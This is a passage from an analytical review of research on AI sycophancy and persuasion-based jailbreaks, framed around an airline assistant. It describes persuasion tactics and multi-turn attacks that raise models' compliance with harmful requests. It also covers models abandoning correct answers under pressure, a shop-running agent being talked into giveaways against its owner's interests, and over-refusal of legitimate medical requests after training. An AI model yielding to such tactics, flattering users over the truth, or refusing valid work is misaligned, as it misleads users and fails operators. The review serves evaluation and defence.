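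Au and Noronha tried several remedies on small models, and none worked consistently across models and types of pressure. The most effective single prompt change was an instruction to hold evidence-based positions. Telling the model that it had a stable identity helped mainly against identity arguments. Asking the model to reason about its position first sometimes backfired, because it argued both sides and drifted towards the user's. Adjusting internal activity clearly reduced capitulation in one model, but the effect was less consistent in another, where capitulation occasionally increased. The tests of these internal adjustments used only six questions per type, too few to tell whether the adjusted models had also stopped accepting good reasons to change their answers.

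### Illogical medical requests

The first message can also contain a false premise. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead, even though the two were the same drug. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match the brand and generic names almost perfectly, so ignorance does not explain the results.

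GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama3-8B wrote it for 47. Llama3-70B did best, refusing 21 of the 50 requests. The researchers then told the models that they could refuse and asked them to recall how the two names were related. With both additions to the prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the correct reason. Llama3-8B also refused much more often, but usually without explaining what was wrong.

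Those instructions would be hard to rely on in practice, because someone has to anticipate the factual error in each request. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two of the models on 300 examples of good replies. On cancer drugs that were not in the training examples, GPT-4o-mini then refused all 100 requests, up from 12, and gave the correct reason in 79 of them. The improvement carried over to similar mistakes about singers, writers and places.

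In Chen and colleagues' own check, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20 legitimate requests after training and Llama3-8B with 12, which casts doubt on their claim that the training did not lead to over-refusal. The models did explain their refusals, and 20 requests is a small sample, but refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious fault in a medical assistant. The distinction between legitimate and illegitimate requests is also finer than the experiment makes it look, because a brand-name product can have a problem that its generic equivalent lacks, such as a contaminated batch. Ten of the legitimate requests concerned real safety recalls.

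All five models are old, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about current products. The method is still useful because it tests separately whether a model can state a fact correctly and whether it applies that fact when a user assumes the opposite. A user could easily make such a request without hostile intent, for example a patient who does not know that two names refer to the same drug.

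### When changing the answer is right

Yielding can be rational, since the user may know better. Suppose the airline's assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, and customers object to 60 per cent of its wrong answers but only 5 per cent of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, customers object to 60 wrong ones and 45 right ones, so an answer that draws an objection is more likely to be wrong than right, even if the customer gives no reason. But in a pushback test, the scripted user objects whether or not the answer is right, so the objection is not evidence of a mistake. The model may not be able to tell whether it is talking to a customer or being tested.

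A user's objection is a good reason to check the answer again, but a poor reason to adopt whatever the user proposes. On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new calculations in 15 per cent of its replies when nobody objected, and in 70 to 91 per cent under four of the six polite objections. At least 84 per cent of those recalculated replies ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 often skipped the calculation. When it skipped it after a fairly confident opposing opinion, it switched sides 98 per cent of the time. Across all its replies to that opinion, it also abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

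Some benchmarks have counted corrections as sycophancy. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark of mathematical and medical questions, reported sycophancy in about 58 per cent of cases, but most of those were changes from wrong to right, according to the summary in *PARROT* (2025). *FIGS* (2026) examined SYCON-Bench's method on scenarios where the user had a valid correction, and found that 14 of 25 recorded flips were correct updates. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) avoids the problem by counting only changes from right to wrong, though a model that never changes its answer would still get a perfect score.

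#### Testing resistance and acceptance together

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, built a test that such a model would fail. In half of the conversations, the model starts with a right answer and is given an argument for a wrong one. In the other half, it starts with a wrong answer and is given an argument for the right one. They also trained models to resist bad persuasion, accept good persuasion, or do both, using arguments between two small models about trivia questions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

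| Training | Accuracy when it should resist | Accuracy when it should accept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only for resistance left the model almost unable to accept a correction. It did not improve the model's average resistance, and results varied widely between training runs, some of which produced a model that refused to answer. On the smaller Mistral-7B, the training raised resistance from 25.3 to 64.7 per cent but lowered acceptance of corrections from 65.6 to 22.4 per cent.

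An ordinary pushback test would have made resistance training look successful because it measures only how much accuracy falls. When a user simply questioned its answers, the untrained Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 73.1 to 40.1 per cent accuracy. The model trained only to resist lost 0.4 points, but it had started at 43.9 per cent. The model trained on both skills stayed at about 73 per cent.

Newer work suggests that the balance is harder to achieve than these results imply. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models with two kinds of message. One proposed a wrong answer without support, and the other supplied a reference note with evidence for the right one. The models abandoned between 17 and 74 per cent of their right answers under unsupported pressure, and used the evidence to correct between 54 and 64 per cent of their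 wrong ones. On one set of fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1-8B to withstand pressure lowered the rate at which it abandoned right answers without evidence by 32.9 percentage points, but also lowered the rate at which it used evidence to correct wrong ones by about 50. Training for both skills at once reduced this trade-off but did not remove it.

The source of the evidence also mattered. When the same note appeared as the user's own claim, the four models corrected only 40 to 56 per cent of their wrong answers. The test cannot show whether that caution is sensible. Its notes always support the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would get a perfect score for accepting evidence.

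*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) gives models deliberately false context and counts a model as stubborn if it keeps its original, correct answer. That rule is reasonable when the operator supplies the context and wants the model to follow it. For the airline, the rule would be right for a new refund policy from the company's own database, but not for a forged one that a customer had pasted into the chat.

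## Being talked into a request that should be refused

A customer who booked three days ago asks the airline's assistant for a refund, and it refuses under the 24-hour rule. She then says she is a senior manager at the airline, or praises the assistant for being helpful all morning, and asks again. Neither remark makes her eligible for a refund. If the assistant now gives her one, ordinary persuasion has made it abandon a justified refusal.

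To measure how often this happens, a tester sends the same request many times with and without the persuasive remark, each time in a new conversation, and compares the compliance rates, much as Huang and Zhang did with objections. The control, which is the version without the remark, should be similar in length and tone, because a longer or friendlier message might itself change the result. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues used this design in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (2026), giving 20 models unsafe clinical instructions with either a neutral control or one of six kinds of social pressure.

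The choice of request also affects what the tester can learn. If a model always complies with the control version, persuasion cannot raise its compliance rate. If it refuses both versions every time, the tester learns only that this particular remark failed.

### Classic persuasion principles

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) ran the test on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers included Robert Cialdini, the psychologist whose seven principles of persuasion they tested. In each conversation, they asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. They ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of the seven principles, two requests and two versions of each message, for a total of 28,000.

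The model complied with 33.3 per cent of the control requests and 72.0 per cent of the persuasive ones. The increase was similar for insults (from 28.1 to 67.4 per cent) and for the drug (from 38.5 to 76.5 per cent).

The seven control messages behind these averages all contained the same drug request, but compliance ranged from 0.7 per cent for the bare request to 99.9 per cent for the flattery control, which complimented people in general instead of the model. The researchers had written that control as neutral, yet it raised compliance by 99 percentage points over the bare request, as much as the most effective principle did. Because compliance was already so high in the control, flattering the model could hardly raise it any further.

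The most effective principle was commitment, in which the model first grants a milder request. It produced 100 per cent compliance with both test requests. But the control for commitment had no earlier exchange, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of commitment from the effect of having any compliant reply in the conversation.

The effect shrank when the researchers tried more cases. With three more insults and two more drugs, it averaged 28 percentage points over 70,000 conversations, compared with 39 in the original experiment. In a pilot, they also tested 49 combinations of request and persuasion principle on the larger GPT-4o. The model always complied with the control version in 12 of these, and never complied with either version in 10. In the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23 to 33 per cent. The average increase across all 49 was less than 6 points, counting the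 first 22 as no effect.

Neither request is a very good stand-in for serious misuse. An insult the user asked for does little harm, and the grader recorded only whether the model explained how to make the drug, not whether the explanation was correct.

### The same test on newer models

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment on three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. Across 126,000 conversations about how to make six regulated substances, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent.

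| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Control | Persuasive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The request comes from a respected expert | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already granted a milder request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
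| Social proof | Other people make the same request | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | The person asking belongs to the same group | 23% | 45% |

Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Some effects were far larger than the average. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with one request rose from 6 to 66 per cent when the person asking was a relative rather than a stranger.

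The control for commitment was apparently the bare request again, since the published example shows one. If so, the models complied more often with the bare request (47 per cent) than with messages that used authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. They complied even less often with the controls for those four principles, which suggests that the surrounding text reduced compliance and the persuasive cue only partly offset the reduction. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, had complied more often with every persuasive version than with the bare request.

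A matched control suits a psychologist who wants to isolate the cue's effect, but the airline needs to know whether a manipulative customer gets further than one who just asks. On these figures, commitment and social proof clearly help such a customer, scarcity probably does, and the other four do not, at least as the researchers worded them. The researchers warn against ranking the principles by these results, since different wording could change the order.

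The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied in a pilot. This made an effect easier to detect, but the 16-point increase therefore does not apply to requests that models always refuse, which presumably include many of the most dangerous ones.

It is also hard to say how much models have improved since the 2025 experiment. The increase fell from 39 points to 16, but the requests, grading and wording changed along with the models. In an interview with Dolan for *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (2026), Meincke and Shapiro said that compliance drops sharply when a newer model detects a persuasion tactic, so they had to make some of their appeals less obvious. Clumsy flattery may now work less well than no flattery, and the 16-point increase comes from appeals that were worded with some care.

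The grader used three levels because newer models often give part of an answer. According to Dolan, the compliance figures count partial answers as well as full ones. Two people checked a sample of 70 conversations, and their ratings correlated with the grader's at about 0.73. Some individual labels may therefore be wrong, but many of these errors should cancel out when the tester subtracts one rate from the other.

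### One message or a whole conversation

A user who gets a refusal can also keep talking. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single prompts with longer conversations on 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so benefits if customers believe that models need extra protection. Their report does include results that complicate the case for buying such products, and a section on its limitations.

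Each model received 2,006 single prompts. In the multi-turn test, attackers who could adapt to the replies made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks per model. The attack success rates below are percentages of single prompts or of multi-turn attacks, not of conversations.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
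| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |

For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 points. Five of these did worse in conversations, but Amazon's three Nova models did much better. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of any model, although it failed on a third of the single prompts. A buyer who looked only at single prompts would have ranked it below Gemini 3 Pro, which failed on almost three quarters of the multi-turn attacks.

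Conley and Chang do not explain why the Nova models improved. One possible reason is that the two tests used different requests. The report never states that the requests were the same, and the categories it lists differ. Single prompts were most successful at eliciting hate speech, profanity and specialized advice, while the list for conversations includes murder and attempts to extract the system prompt. Running both tests on each model is a weaker comparison than sending each model the same requests both ways. The differences in scores therefore show that a single-prompt score poorly predicts the multi-turn score, but they do not show that conversation itself caused the change.

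Laban and colleagues found that cooperative conversations can also reduce performance, so even using an identical set of requests would not prove that persuasion was responsible.

The multi-turn figures are success rates per attack, so they look lower than a customer might expect. There were about 4.8 attacks per conversation. If Claude Opus 4.5 failed independently on 11.2 per cent of attacks, about 43 per cent of conversations would contain at least one success. If the successes were concentrated in a few conversations, the share could be far lower. The report does not give the share of conversations with at least one success, which an operator would need to estimate how many users succeed.

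Conley and Chang recommend publishing results separately for each attack strategy. Average success across the models ranged from 20 per cent for gradual escalation to 30 per cent for role-play. The gap between the strongest and weakest model was 80 to 89 percentage points within each strategy and 80 points for all strategies combined, so most of the variation was between models. Separate figures can still show where a particular model is weak, but they would not have changed the overall picture much.

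Cisco's researchers also chose the prompts and attacks partly for their high success rates, rather than sampling them from real traffic, and tested the models without the operator's system prompts or filters. The labels come from Cisco's existing evaluation process, and the report gives no figures for their accuracy.

#### Reasoning on and off

Switching reasoning on for Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent. This comparison is cleaner than the one between single prompts and conversations because both versions faced the same evaluation. The 44.8-point drop is also too large to be chance, since the margin of error is about 12 points even if each conversation counts as only one observation, which leaves fewer than 100 for each version.

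Reasoning also lowered the success rate for single prompts, from 34.2 to 24.0 per cent. Li and colleagues also found that Qwen3-32B gave up fewer correct answers with reasoning on. But the reasoning version of Grok still had the third-highest multi-turn success rate of the 15 models, and the three models in Meincke and colleagues' later experiment could still be persuaded with reasoning on. Cisco tested the setting on only one model, so the reduction may be larger or smaller in others.

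An airline might switch reasoning off to get faster or cheaper replies, and its customers would have no way of knowing. Conley and Chang want model providers to publish how such settings affect safety. This seems reasonable, since testing a model with one setting can give a badly wrong estimate of its safety with the other.

### A small test with early successes

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested whether a model's refusals gradually weaken when an attacker persists. An attacker model held one conversation with each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 for each of five harmful goals. The same three models scored each reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a reply counted as a success for the attacker if at least two of them gave it 4 or more. A conversation ended at the first success or after ten rounds.

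The attacker succeeded in four of the 15 conversations (26.7 per cent). Three successes came in the first round, when the attacker presented the request as legitimate professional or academic work. The fourth came in the second round, after the model had refused and the attacker had changed the framing. In the other 11 conversations, the scores varied at first and then settled near refusal. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the models may have become firmer as they detected hostile intent.

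Part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. A conversation ends as soon as it succeeds, so later rounds contain only the combinations of model and goal for which every earlier round failed. The success rate would therefore fall from round to round as the easy cases dropped out, even if the models did not change during a conversation. This would not explain why scores moved towards refusal within the conversations that continued.

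The sample is also very small. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall success rate runs from about 8 to 55 per cent. None of the 11 conversations that continued past the second round succeeded, but the true success rate for such conversations in rounds three to ten could still be as high as 24 per cent. Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher who had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them, warns against treating any of the results as a stable property of the models.

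### Why the two tests differ

Cisco's results seem to show that conversation makes models less safe, while *ADVERSA* seems to show that it makes little difference after the opening. Both could be right, because the two tests measured different things.

The two studies' headline rates are not comparable, because *ADVERSA*'s 26.7 per cent is a share of conversations rather than of individual attacks. Its attacker sent 112 messages, of which 3.6 per cent succeeded. Measured per attack, the two models that appear in both studies did far better in *ADVERSA*.

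| Model | Cisco, share of attacks | *ADVERSA*, share of messages | *ADVERSA*, share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.2% | 2 of 32 (6%) | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.5% | 1 of 42 (2%) | 1 of 5 |

The stopping rule may partly explain this gap. *ADVERSA* can record only one success per conversation. The Cisco report does not describe when its conversations ended. If they continued after a success, one breach could have led to several more. Littlewood and colleagues' point that later breaches may take little effort also applies within a conversation.

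Attacker skill is probably important as well. Owiredu-Ashley trained the attacker on single messages rather than conversations. In preliminary runs of up to 30 turns, it drifted from its goal after about 15 and started thanking the target for its insights. In the main experiment, which was limited to ten rounds, the attacker was instructed to stay on task but still refused to write an attack three times. An attacker of this kind is much better at openings, where *ADVERSA* found its successes, than at follow-ups.

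*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* provides more direct evidence that the attacker's skill matters. When the researchers replaced their reasoning attackers with a non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3, and kept the same instructions, only 4 of 900 replies received the highest harm score. A tester who used only DeepSeek-V3 might have concluded that conversation posed almost no risk.

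The order of events in a conversation could also matter. In Meincke and colleagues' commitment test, the model complied more often after it had granted a milder request. In *ADVERSA*, the attacker usually began with a refusal already in the history, and later replies tended to be refusals too. Both results fit Huang and Zhang's finding that models tend to repeat an answer already in the conversation. If so, building up from small concessions would work better than arguing with a refusal. However, Cisco's figures offer little support for this, since gradual escalation had the lowest average success rate of its five strategies.

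More rounds in one conversation also differ from more separate tries. If earlier refusals make later ones more likely, the repeated-try formula will overestimate what an attacker gains by continuing the same conversation. But the attacker can start a new conversation with no refusals in its history. *ADVERSA* ran only one conversation per combination, so it cannot show how often a second or tenth would have worked.

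A fairer experiment would have one attacker try each request in two ways, with ten messages in one conversation and with one message in each of ten new conversations. The attacker would send all ten messages even after a success, and the experiment would report both the share of messages and the share of requests that succeeded. If the long conversation succeeded more often, the difference would be due to the conversation and not to extra chances. Neither Cisco nor Owiredu-Ashley ran this comparison.

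### The shopkeeper

All the experiments so far used requests that a model's developer had trained it to refuse. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), by contrast, the attackers mostly wanted discounts. For about a month, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system.

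The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But the same employees talked it into issuing many discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When one of them questioned whether a staff discount made sense given that almost all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

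People deliberately got Claudius to run the shop against its owner's interests, which was a security failure. It was not a failure of misuse-resistance, because Claudius withheld the dangerous material and a cheap tungsten cube is harmless. A harm benchmark would therefore have given it a good score. The closest equivalent at the airline is the customer who lies about the refund window.

The part of the instructions that Anthropic published does not forbid discounts, and a good shopkeeper sometimes gives one, but persistently selling goods below cost is hard to reconcile with making a profit.

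#### The second phase

In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5) ran the shop with better tools. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive, whose job included stopping the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But the chief executive tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which lost the shop all the revenue from the sale. It rejected more than 100 requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many. The two agents used the same underlying model, and Anthropic believes they shared many of the same blind spots.

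The fall in discounts is weaker evidence of improved resistance than it looks. Anthropic notes that employees had grown tired of pressing for deals and moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below market price. Nobody published a count of attempts, so success rates can't be compared between the phases. Because the models, tools and instructions changed together, it is also impossible to tell how much each contributed.

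Claudius remained vulnerable to unsupported claims. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a particular name. In the resulting confusion, Claudius announced that a human employee had been elected as the actual chief executive. Anthropic later handed the shop to reporters in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, who found their own ways to get things for free.

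Some of the more useful changes did not require Claudius to win an argument with a customer. Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most effective changes. But it had added no special defences against manipulation, and it still saw a wide gap between a capable shopkeeper and a "completely robust" one.

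## Why models that pass benchmarks give way

GPT-4 wrote letters that treated brand-name drugs and their generic versions as different products, even though it knew they were the same. Researchers have proposed several causes for such failures besides ignorance. Some explain sycophancy and others explain weak refusals, and more than one can operate in the same conversation.

### How raters' choices become a reward

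Developers first train a chat model to predict text and then teach it to behave like an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer. The developer fits a reward model, a separate program that gives every reply a score, so that the scores predict the choices. In the most common version,

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

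where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. The developer then trains the chat model to write replies that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this affects agreement with false beliefs. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

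RLHF can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. For example, before RLHF an airline's assistant might agree 20 per cent of the time with customers who wrongly believe that the refund window has closed, and raters might choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one 55 per cent of the time. If all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies another, the scores differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. After RLHF, the assistant would agree 41 per cent of the time at β = 5 and 65 per cent at β = 10.

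If the assistant never agreed with the false claim before training, training would have no agreement to amplify, and the raters' bias would do no harm. The strength of the raters' preferences also matters, not just how often they favour agreement. Suppose they favour agreement by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth. Agreeing then scores slightly lower on average than disagreeing, so gentle training makes the model agree less.

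Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief to each, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the answers more sycophantic on questions where the agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and less sycophantic on the rest.

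The reward models therefore favoured the truth on most questions, but a model trained with RLHF was still more sycophantic overall than its predecessor. The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimization, so it predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

### How much raters favour agreement

The best-known evidence about raters comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons by Anthropic's crowdworkers. The labels recorded how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these labels with 71.3 per cent accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive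 features. Raters also favoured truthful replies, and no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Polish probably explains part of the 95 per cent figure, since the bare corrections gave no details and each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts.

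Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta have since re-examined the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), using a measure that separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. They graded replies in three collections: HH-RLHF, votes by visitors to the model-comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries.

| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less |
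|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters often preferred agreement most strongly when the user was right. When the user was wrong, the datasets differed. On false claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable reply had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery and models learn to supply it.

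The ties do weaken the bias, but even a small bias matters if training amplifies it. Without the ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, compared with 55 per cent in the airline example. Many of those wins were on true claims, though, and the team did not train a model on the data, so nobody knows how much sycophancy this bias would produce. The contrast between the collections is more useful to a developer, because it suggests that the choice of raters and the instructions they receive can reduce the problem.

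Developers also use language models to judge replies, and the judge's written instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring instructions for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model with each set of instructions, and with a matching set that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent with the original instructions and 36.9 per cent with the opposite ones, and it was higher with the original instructions in all 20 pairs. However, the team had picked these values because they tended to make a judge favour sycophantic replies, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

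Preference training cannot be the whole cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to repeat a user's mistakes. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often. The effect of a reward evidently depends on how the developer optimizes for it and on the starting model.

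### Why refusals cover less than ability does

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes of weak refusals. The first is competing aims. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing means disobeying an instruction the model would normally follow. The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns to read many languages, formats and encodings from its enormous training text, but safety training covers far fewer of them, so the model may understand a harmful request in an unusual form without recognizing that it should refuse.

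Wei and colleagues designed attacks around these ideas and tested them on GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, among other models. The attacks succeeded on every request in a set from the developers' own safety tests. Some of the more elaborate attacks worked less well on the weaker GPT-3.5, apparently because it could not follow them. This fits the idea that new abilities create weaknesses that safety training has not yet covered.

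Competition between aims is hard to refute as an explanation because almost every jailbreak includes some request for help. Mismatched generalization makes a clearer prediction, that safety training on the neglected forms should close the gap. FAR.AI's failure to break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with known techniques is consistent with that prediction, although separate filters could have produced the same result. Mismatched generalization explains sycophancy less convincingly, because "are you sure?" is not an unusual form of prompt. Competition between accuracy and pleasing the user explains sycophancy better.

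### The first words of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Each part of a reply depends on the parts before it, so a reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens by agreeing usually goes on to help.

Qi and colleagues tested how much the first words of a reply to a harmful request affect whether a model refuses, by writing those words themselves. Models without safety training mostly went on to refuse when given the start of a refusal. Models with safety training became much more likely to help when given the start of a compliant reply. The researchers also trained a model on examples in which a harmful reply breaks off and turns into a refusal, which made it more resistant to attacks that supply a compliant opening.

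These were small open models, now old, and the airline's customers cannot normally write the start of the assistant's reply. The account also doesn't explain why an ordinary conversation would produce a compliant opening. It may explain why Grok 4.1 Fast resisted multi-turn attacks better with reasoning on, because a model that reasons first has more chance to reconsider before its reply begins. But Conley and Chang did not test that explanation, and longer reasoning could help in other ways.

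### Drift away from the assistant's character

A model can imitate many kinds of speaker, and developers train it to play a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, working with Anthropic, looked for this character inside three open models by recording the models' internal activity as they played several hundred roles. The main direction of variation in that activity ran from assistant-like roles to much stranger ones.

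They then tracked the models' position along that direction during simulated conversations. The models stayed close to the assistant's character when discussing coding, but tended to move away from it in emotional conversations with vulnerable users and in philosophical ones about the model's own nature. Models that had moved further were more likely to give harmful replies. When the researchers kept the internal activity within its normal range, harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks fell by roughly half, with little loss on capability benchmarks.

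That intervention is better evidence than the correlation because it tests whether changing the proposed cause changes the result. About half the harmful replies remained, so drift is only part of the explanation. Drift also cannot easily explain failures on the opening message, which made up three of the four successful attacks in *ADVERSA*. The three models are open and moderately sized, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

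### Training models to be warm

A developer can also make a model less reliable by changing its conversational style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on five models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). *Nature* published an extended version in 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its content. They instructed it to express empathy, reassure the user, use informal language and validate the user's feelings. They then trained four open models and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies and compared each warm model with its original.

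The test used 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, plus 125 about conspiracy theories and similar disinformation. Some versions of the questions added a sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the model, or the importance of the answer. Others added a wrong belief, such as that the capital of France is London. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers. On a sample, its grades agreed with one human grader's 90 per cent of the time and with another's 86 per cent.

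Models trained to be warm had higher error rates on all four question sets, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. For example, when asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small answered that many people believed he had escaped, and it cited declassified documents in support. After adjustment for differences between models and question sets, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 points on questions without added context. The increase was 11.9 points when users said they were sad and 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for the model.

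When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. The gap was already 7.6 points when users stated no belief, so most of it was a general loss of accuracy rather than the increased sycophancy that Ibrahim and colleagues describe. The false belief added only about 3.4 points. When users expressed an emotion as well as a wrong belief, the unadjusted gap averaged 12.1 points, compared with 6.8 on the plain questions.

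The table compares the models before and after warmth training, using the detailed results in the preprint.

| Model | Errors, plain questions | Errors, sad user with a wrong belief | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Harmful requests refused (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.2% → 12.2% | 10.8% → 17.7% | 84.3% → 82.2% | 85.9% → 86.7% | 98.7% → 98.5% |
| Llama-70B | 21.5% → 26.3% | 28.1% → 38.3% | 83.4% → 83.3% | 89.3% → 88.9% | 95.4% → 93.5% |
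| Llama-8B | 29.3% → 29.5% | 33.6% → 48.6% | 63.8% → 55.2% | 77.1% → 75.2% | 97.9% → 98.3% |
| Mistral-Small | 17.0% → 32.1% | 25.5% → 39.4% | 70.5% → 70.5% | 84.9% → 82.2% | 51.5% → 52.1% |
| Qwen-32B | 17.3% → 27.0% | 23.2% → 50.7% | 81.7% → 82.9% | 86.3% → 86.4% | 99.0% → 98.7% |

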